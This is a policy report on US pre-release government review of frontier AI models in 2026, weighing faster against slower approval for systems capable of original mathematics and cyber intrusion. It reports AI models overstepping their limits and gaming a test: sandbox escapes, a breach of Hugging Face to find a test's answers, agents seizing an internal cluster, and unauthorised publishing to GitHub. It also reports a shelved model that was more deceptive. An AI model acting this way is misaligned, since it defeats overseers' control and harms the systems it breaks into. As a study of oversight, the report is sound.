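# Whether AI systems capable of original science and cyber intrusion should receive faster or slower government approval

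## What would the government be approving, and what do "faster" and "slower" mean?

In a pre-release review, a government examines a new AI model before its developer opens it to customers. This became a regular step in the United States in 2026 for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A frontier model can use the same set of trained parameters, its "weights", to write software, search for a mathematical proof or look for security holes in a network. Officials who decide on its release therefore decide on all of these uses together, unless someone finds a way to separate them.

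In the last week of July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to brief the Trump administration on an unreleased model. Semafor reported that he would meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while the White House was rushing to finish a voluntary review process by 1 August. According to The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), citing Axios, Altman wanted speedy approval for a system that had settled an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture and had also broken into another company. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had entered its systems during a test of their hacking ability, to look for the test's answers.

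### One model or several?

The Next Web reported that a single model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, repeatedly escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during OpenAI's own use, and breached Hugging Face. If that were right, officials deciding whether to approve the model's release would have been considering one system capable of both original science and cyber intrusion. OpenAI's posts support only part of this account.

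The same OpenAI model was behind both the mathematics and the sandbox escapes. When OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on 20 May, it credited an unnamed internal model built for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from 20 July, identifies that model as the one whose internal use the company had paused because the model kept finding ways around restrictions. OpenAI restored limited access for staff after adding new monitoring.

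On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two models had taken part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was by then on general release, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July, two days after The Next Web's article, OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. Before then, it was natural to assume that the prototype was the model Altman was about to show in Washington. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later called the prototype Internal Model 1 and described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

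Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman's main subject in Washington was Astra. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) states that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

It is unclear whether the model behind the Erdős result was an early Astra, and whether it was the same as Internal Model 1 or closely related to it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from 1 August, credits ten new results to "an internal version of Astra" but the Erdős disproof in May only to "an unreleased model". The different wording suggests two models but doesn't prove it. OpenAI describes both the Erdős model and Internal Model 1 as internal and unusually persistent. But it says the training runs that led to Internal Model 1 started in May and June, and by 20 May outside mathematicians had already checked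 the Erdős proof and written a companion paper. The two are therefore probably not the same model, though OpenAI has not ruled it out in any of these posts.

Astra is somewhat more closely connected to the summer's intrusions than "no part in the incident" suggests. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI describes a further event on 19 July, in which agents (models working through a task with tools and little supervision) took administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI's research network. The model running those agents came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI calls it a distinct model because it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

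Astra, the candidate for approval, had done original mathematics and had not hacked Hugging Face, but a related model had broken into OpenAI. Nearly all of this rests on OpenAI's own account, which the security company CrowdStrike helped to check. Correcting the record is fair to Astra, but the question remains because OpenAI's evaluations found Astra considerably better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did take part in the breach.

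### What officials have in front of them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities so they can fix them, which is why nobody in this debate proposes eliminating the skill of finding them.

OpenAI measures the skill against its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stricter safeguards begin. The top level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given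 only the goal. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level.

Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get a model to do. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, separate programs that scan conversations for abuse, checks on who holds an account, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can halt its work. A test that OpenAI built after the breach shows how much safeguards matter. A model's tendency to attack the infrastructure around it could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT use.

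The White House cleared the GPT-5.6 series for launch on 9 July after technical testing, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI were taking part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials had not necessarily made a mistake, because they had cleared the model for public use with its full safeguards, and OpenAI was running the same weights with most of those safeguards removed.

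That was internal use, meaning a developer's own training, testing and use of a model before, or apart from, any access for outsiders. Pre-release review applies to internal use only indirectly. Internal Model 1 would never have come up for review, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

Companies usually give outside access to a few partners first. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials. Opening a model to successively larger groups is called staged release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced another staged release, in which some organisations got the model on launch day and paying ChatGPT users and software developers got it over the following days. A company can also stage access to a single ability.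 OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Giving vetted users access that the public does not have is known as trusted access.

All of these forms leave the weights on the developer's computers, where the developer can change the safeguards or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its developer can publish a better version later but cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded. A mistaken approval is therefore far more damaging for an open-weight model than for one its developer still hosts.

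### Notification, review, licensing and recall

Press reports use "approval" for several kinds of government involvement, which bind a company to very different degrees. Under notification, the developer tells officials about a coming release and may proceed even if they object. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* described Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, as a request for 30 days' notice of powerful new models.

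Voluntary review goes further because officials can test the model itself. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the administration's framework could give them access for up to 30 days before release. A model that officials place under this process is called a covered frontier model.

Licensing means that the law forbids release until an authority permits it. The Next Web notes that the June order expressly creates no such requirement. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported in the same week that Altman would argue against mandatory approval and ask Congress for more money for government testing instead.

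In a recall, officials make a developer withdraw a model after its release. In June, Anthropic revoked access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a directive from the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By 2 July the government had lifted the export controls on Fable, according to Kahn's *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026). This kind of recall depends on the developer's control of the weights.

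In the summer of 2026, the United States officially had voluntary review and no licensing, but the difference was small in practice. Altman told Axios that the review of Astra was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." In July, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that the newest top models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had received government nods before wide release. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product for weeks has good reason to wait for the nod. The useful definition of approval is therefore any government decision that a model's release waits for, whether or not a law requires it.

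### Length, proof and breadth

Someone who calls for faster approval may want officials to take less time, ask for less evidence, or give more people access to the model. A government can change any one of these without changing the others.

The length of a review depends on when you start counting. Altman previewed Astra to officials in late July. During August OpenAI was still delaying parts of the model's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and by 3 September Altman had confirmed that the administration had reviewed it. The review took about five weeks if counted from the briefing, but presumably much less if counted from the day the safeguards were ready. The drawback of starting early is that officials test a model and safeguards that will change before the public gets them.

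The standard of proof is what evidence must exist before the government approves a model, and who must supply it. The least demanding option is for officials to read the developer's summary of its own tests. Officials can also run their own tests or ask for a safety case, a written argument from evidence that a particular use of the model is acceptably safe. What happens if officials don't decide matters as much as the documents. If the developer may release the model once the review period ends, officials have to find any danger before then. If release requires approval, the developer has to show that the model is safe, and an overworked office delays every release. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the American standard is because the White House decided not to publish its evaluation framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, August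 2026).

Breadth covers who gets the model afterwards and on what conditions. The model could go to vetted partners or to the public, with or without its hacking functions, and either through the developer's servers or as a download.

Suppose two agencies review the same model. The first takes six days, which its testers spend trying to get a working exploit past the safeguards. They succeed, so the agency limits the model to fifty vetted security teams until the developer has closed the gap. The second agency takes thirty days, but the file sits in a queue for most of that time. An official then reads the developer's summary in an afternoon and clears the model for everyone. The six-day review is much stricter, although comparing the two by duration alone would suggest the opposite.

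Real cases are harder to read because one setting is usually hidden. With GPT-5.6, the public could see the breadth, since access began with customers the government had to clear (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). It could also see the rough length, about two weeks between that limited preview and the wide launch. It could see almost nothing about proof. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he did not detail them, so they may have been substantial or cosmetic.

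Separating the settings also makes Altman's position look less contradictory than it did that summer. During the July visit on which he was reportedly seeking speedy approval, he also said that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that in September he expected companies like his to slow their releases so that controls could catch up. A developer can hold a model back until its safeguards work and still want a prompt answer from the government once they do. A request for speed does not show whether OpenAI would also accept a high standard of proof.

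### Why the question is hard

Officials may be unable to approve a model for discovery while holding back its capacity for intrusion, because both may draw on the same general abilities: sustaining a long chain of reasoning, trying many approaches, and continuing past the first obstacle. OpenAI argues that the persistence that suited its own Erdős model to open problems also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted.

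In one episode during internal use, that model showed both research and intrusion abilities. OpenAI had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model came up with a significantly better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the model followed the contest's rules, which were to submit on the public site GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then published. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a string of later records cites it.

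Sometimes the research is itself a security matter. One of Astra's ten results concerns the closest vector problem, a question about lattices that bears on encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that days earlier Anthropic had reported cryptographic weaknesses that its model had found. A reviewer who wanted to permit mathematics but forbid attacks on security would have to decide how to classify such work.

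A model capable of both science and hacking will not necessarily do both. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but stayed within its authorised limits far more reliably in tests. If that holds outside the tests, better training can make a model less likely to break into systems on its own initiative without reducing its scientific ability. Such training does less to stop a person from using the model for an attack, perhaps by presenting the work as legitimate defence. OpenAI treats the two dangers as separate pathways, and a reviewer needs evidence on both, because a model that never exceeds its instructions is still dangerous if an attacker can give them.

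## How did the United States review new models in 2026, and how long did it take?

At the start of 2026, the US government relied on 2024 agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

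### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington. Anthropic's developers considered it too dangerous to release, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. The company voluntarily delayed the release, the first notable delay of the year, and offered a preview version to selected cyber defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

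The government responded by extending its existing testing arrangement to more companies. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing unit, access to models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Days after the announcement, CAISI staff were told to take it down and were given no reason.

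Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* describes an administration divided over whether the Commerce Department's civilian testers or the national security agencies should examine the models, and over how binding the examination should be. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before its maker can sell it. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the former AI adviser David Sacks quickly played this down. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months whatever American companies did, so the urgent job was to harden American systems. Hassett then said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

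The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the draft order that reached President Trump still required a 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. AI companies objected that this would slow them down while Chinese competitors faced nothing similar. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On 2 June he privately signed a narrower version, which cut the review to a maximum of 30 days and made it voluntary. Making the review voluntary probably mattered more than shortening it, since a company can decline a voluntary review of any length.

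### What section 3 of the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the full text of Executive Order 14409, sets out the review process in section 3. The order allowed 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process. It put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They only had to consult Commerce, through NIST, so on paper the national security side had won most of the argument about who should do the testing.

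Officials first develop tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a covered frontier model. The tests and the threshold are classified, though officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting others in the Department of War, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.

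The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that can do original mathematics and break into networks meets the same threshold as one that can only break into networks. Section 3 contains no instruction for officials to weigh possible discoveries against possible damage, though they may do so anyway. The order has no provision for approving a model faster because of what it could discover.

The order then sets out a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will have the model early. These partners could include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which the order mentions elsewhere as organisations that might get covered models to defend themselves. Early access is meant to let defenders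 find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

The order gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", although press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. Suppose a company hands over a model on 1 September and officials use the full period. Partners get it on 1 October. If the company then waits 13 days before opening it to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public gets it on 14 October, 43 days after the government did. A supporter of the order could correctly reply that the last 13 days aren't review, because defenders are already using the model, but a scientist without partner status still waits 43 days.

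Section 3 ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critiques including the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argue that the government created one in practice, but that dispute concerns its legal powers more than timing. A less noticed clause near the end of the order also affects timing. It denies anyone a legally enforceable right under the order, so a developer could not use the order to make officials answer by day 30. Section 3 also does not provide for what happens if they have not finished by then. On paper, the developer can go ahead, because the process is voluntary.

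The Congressional Research Service also warned in July that developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order relied on money that agencies already had and left unclear what resources the testers would get. Without knowing how many people will be testing, it is hard to judge how much they can do within the 30-day limit.

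### Fable 5: withdrawn three days after launch

Before officials had built any of this, the Commerce Department intervened by other means. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and described the safeguards as deliberately cautious so that the company could release the model "both safely and quickly". Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the US government".

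On 12 June the department, citing national security, imposed export controls that banned only foreign access to both models. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Anthropic disputed the controls but took the models offline for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

The models came back online on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). During the 19 days they were offline, Anthropic and the government held discussions that, Smillie reported, led the company to add cybersecurity safeguards. Officials had in effect blocked all access to Fable until Anthropic met a higher standard of proof, but nobody outside the talks knows what that standard was.

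The 19 days were not a review under section 3, which covers the period before release. But they show that working with one part of the government can do little for a company if another part is unhappy. Some officials had been cooperating with Anthropic on the launch of Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department stopped it.

### GPT-5.6: thirteen days, or at least twenty-seven

The Fable episode may explain the government's caution about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and, according to Axios, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the formal request to limit the launch. A source told Axios that they made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like"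 capability, and that the administration wanted to be sure such models had adequate safeguards.

The limited preview began on 26 June. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described a milder procedure, in which it sent officials the names of possible customers and they gave feedback. The company expected to extend the list the following week. The government cleared the model for general release on 8 July, and OpenAI released it the next day.

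The public got access to the model 13 days after the first customers did. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June, so officials were involved for at least 27 days before the public launch. This longer period is closer to the review described in the order because it includes the time when officials could see the model and partners could not, although officials may have spent little of that time testing it.

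It is also hard to say how much of the 13-day delay the government caused. OpenAI had used 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on specialised chips) on automated attempts to find weaknesses in its own model, and it planned another two weeks of testing by people before the general launch. The government's request caused little or none of the delay if OpenAI would have done that testing anyway, but most of it if OpenAI added the two weeks because officials wanted more evidence. Altman had told staff he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", which fits both explanations.

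The White House stepped in even though GPT-5.6 was below Critical, the highest level of ability in OpenAI's own rules. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI went along with the review but said that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default". After the review, Altman told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and predicted that the next review would go more smoothly.

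### The framework nobody outside has read

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed at a meeting with the industry, and Axios' *Scoop* reports their accounts.

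According to the sources, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework excludes open-weight models, which greatly affects what a delay can achieve. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order, by contrast, makes coverage depend on a measured level of cyber ability. A developer whose model is slightly behind the best but unusually good at hacking could not tell from either description whether the government would want to see it. The sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the process.

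The rules on handling the models are more specific and would require high-security environments, detailed logs of who used the models, and limits on employees' access during the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat information in federal systems could attract attackers. If someone stole the weights from a government computer, the effect would be much like accidentally releasing an open-weight model.

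Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This avoids testing a version that will still change, but testing is more likely to delay release when the company has little other work left to do on the model. A review of an earlier version can run alongside the company's own work without delaying release. Companies could submit an early version for review and then the final version for a short check, but it isn't known whether the framework provides for this.

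Several administration officials would carry out each review, with no single office in charge. That could prevent another case like Fable's, in which one department undid the work of others, but each review could also take as long as its slowest participant. The briefing left much else unclear, including which trusted partners would get early access and whether a foreign government could be one.

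### Astra and the models of the autumn

GPT-6 Astra was the first major OpenAI model to reach the public after the framework was complete. Altman told Axios that its review was a "productive process", but did not say how long it took. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just over 30 days after the White House announced that the framework was ready, so officials could have used the full 30 days. Nothing public shows that they did, or that the NSA formally designated Astra as covered.

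OpenAI was also holding the model back to strengthen the safeguards that Astra's Critical rating required. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) dated the pause to about a month before the launch. The government's review and OpenAI's postponement therefore probably overlapped for much of August, and outsiders cannot tell which finished last.

Later that month OpenAI went further and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cited the Wall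 Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

A classified benchmark of hacking ability is not designed to find this kind of problem. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to stay within its limits, so it might have been more dangerous even if the two had scored the same on every test of cyber skill. Officials may look at more than the benchmark once they have a model. But the only frontier model known to have failed a pre-release check outright in 2026 failed one run by its own developer.

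Google released each of its two autumn models to a limited group first and more widely 13 days later. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to approved cybersecurity partners on 30 September and opened it more widely on 13 October. Google announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, again for selected defenders first, and said it wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a broad release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the public launch on 10 November.

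Carbon is the only later model with a recorded government review. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reported that Google said at the announcement that Carbon was taking part in the government's voluntary testing before release. Google gave no start date. If officials had Carbon for the full 30 days before the first partners did, they received it around 28 September, two days before Google announced Argon. More likely, they had it for a shorter time or kept testing while the defenders were using it. Either would fit the framework, since 30 days is a maximum and taking part is voluntary.

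It is unclear whether officials reviewed the other two models, or for how long. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and offered the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass its checks. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Officials probably did see both models, because each succeeded one that the government had already stopped or examined. But that is a guess, and outsiders could not tell a quick review from no review.

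### The delays side by side

The table includes delays that companies chose, because a customer waiting for a model can't distinguish them from delays the government imposed. The lengths are calendar days between the dates given above, and some are limits rather than exact counts.

| Model | Delay | Length | Who imposed it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release after the April announcement | About two months until Fable 5, a public model of the same class | Anthropic | Too dangerous to release |
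| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June to 1 July, after launch | 19 days | Commerce Department | National security; foreign access |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers only, 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | White House request, which OpenAI accepted | "Mythos-like" capability; adequacy of safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Postponed during August | Up to about a month | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards needed at the Critical level |
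| GPT-6 Astra | Government review before 3 September | Not disclosed | Administration, with OpenAI's agreement | Testing under the voluntary process |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Security partners only, 30 September to 13 October | 13 days | Google | Early access for cyber defenders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | No new date; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | OpenAI | Fell short in alignment tests |
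| Gemini 4 Carbon | Cyber defenders only, 28 October to 10 November | 13 days | Google; government testing also under way | Feedback and better guardrails |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only two rows show a delay of known length that the government clearly caused: 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 days for GPT-5.6. Both predate the framework. Their average, 16 days, would be a poor forecast of how long a review takes now, because the Fable 5 delay was a recall under export law and the GPT-5.6 delay came from an improvised arrangement between OpenAI and the White House. No durations have been published for the 30-day review process that replaced them, so there is no completed example to support calling it too slow or too hasty.

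The three delays of 13 days are probably a coincidence, or a sign that companies like to run a limited preview for about two weeks. The White House asked for the first delay, while Google presented its own as a normal way of launching a model with strong hacking skills. If companies now stage such releases by habit, a government request to do so burdens them less than it did in June, but it is also harder to tell who is responsible for the wait. Google might have kept Carbon from the public for 13 days even without government testing.

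The cases are also a skewed sample, because they come from three companies and are the ones that journalists noticed. If officials looked at a model for two days and had no objections, the company had little reason to mention it, so the quickest reviews are the least likely to appear in the table. The table could also understate the delays that review causes. A company that expects trouble may put off submitting a model, or weaken its hacking functions first, and the table would not attribute that delay to the government.

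The dates also can't show whether a longer review finds more. To judge that, we would need to know what officials found, when they found it, and what the developer would have missed without them. The closest thing to evidence is that Anthropic added safeguards during Fable's 19 days offline and that OpenAI made its unspecified changes to GPT-5.6. So waiting changed both products, but perhaps Anthropic could have added the same safeguards in a week with Fable still on sale.

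These few cases show that the government can restrict a frontier model and clear it for the public within two weeks, at least when it has been in touch with the developer beforehand. Faster government approval would not always mean an earlier release. OpenAI spent part of August strengthening Astra's safeguards, so even approval on August 1 might not have brought the launch forward. Approval could not have led to an earlier release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI itself had decided that the model wasn't fit to release.

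## What is gained if a model that does original science is released sooner?

If a model can make discoveries, every month that researchers can't use it may delay some of those discoveries. This is the main argument for faster government approval. The argument holds only if the discoveries depend on people outside the company having the model, and if those people couldn't do the same work with the models they already have.

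### The case for speed

OpenAI based its July pitch on the Erdős result. The Next Web reported that Altman would also promote "knowledge per dollar" as a measure of what AI is worth to businesses. OpenAI sees the result, a geometry theorem with no obvious value to the Treasury or Commerce Department, as evidence of what else the model can do. It argued in May that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields has abilities that are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. If that is right, a delay would hold back research in all of those fields as well as mathematics.

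Daniel Castro gives a different reason in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, a reply to calls for a slowdown that followed warnings from AI researchers in September 2026. He argues that more capable AI could give researchers better tools for scientific modelling, finding vulnerabilities and testing safeguards. Keeping AI less capable might therefore limit both some dangers and the means of dealing with them.

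Castro argues mainly against a pause in development, and a review before release is a much smaller restriction. While officials test the model, the developer can keep training it and use it for its own safety research. Outsiders have to wait, so his argument applies to review mostly because of the delay for independent safety researchers and people who defend computer systems, some of whom already get early access. He also wants governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities, which takes some time.

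### What the models have proved

The Erdős unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat sheet. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully rescaled grid gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

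OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points, for infinitely many values of n, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance one, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The older grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more such pairs. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the paper has no human co-authors, although Lijie Chen ran the model and two other people verified the proof.

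Mathematicians were impressed but had reservations. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new ideas that work elsewhere. The result has almost no practical value for now. With δ at 0.014, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the simple grid's 2n only when there are more than about 3 × 10²¹ points. Delaying this result by a month would have set mathematicians back a month and affected hardly anyone else.

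The low cost of the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August strengthens the case for earlier release. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. A university department could afford that. If Astra had been on sale in July at a similar price, outsiders could have attempted the same problems, or others that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

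The most famous result of the year needed far more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group of agents, with about 10,000 working at once, reached the solution about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so few academic groups could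 have paid for it even if the model had been on sale.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented three more results on 26 October. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems take to solve. In the third, OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. They had been calculating with it for decades without such a proof, so the proof's value is mostly in securing the theory's foundations.

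OpenAI describes these manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians took on this work for Yang–Mills. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

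The committee had kept OpenAI's material private while checking it, and released the last of it on 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement, which happens to be the maximum length of a government review. The committee still favors a short, fixed hold, but wants the wider physics community to decide on one.

Even a computer-checked proof can fail to help readers understand the result. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher complains that another of OpenAI's papers spends pages on routine set-up and then introduces its central idea without drawing attention to it. The paper has a Lean proof, he writes, "But that doesn't give me any understanding." Releasing the next model sooner would give mathematicians more proofs, but they would still need time to read them.

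### Who had the model at the time?

None of these results needed a public release. The Erdős disproof and the ten August results came from unreleased models. The model behind the Navier–Stokes result was stronger than Astra and still in training. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, while the company was still working out how to deploy such abilities more widely. The October results also came from inside OpenAI. Since pre-release review does not stop a developer from using its own model, faster approval would not have produced any of these proofs sooner.

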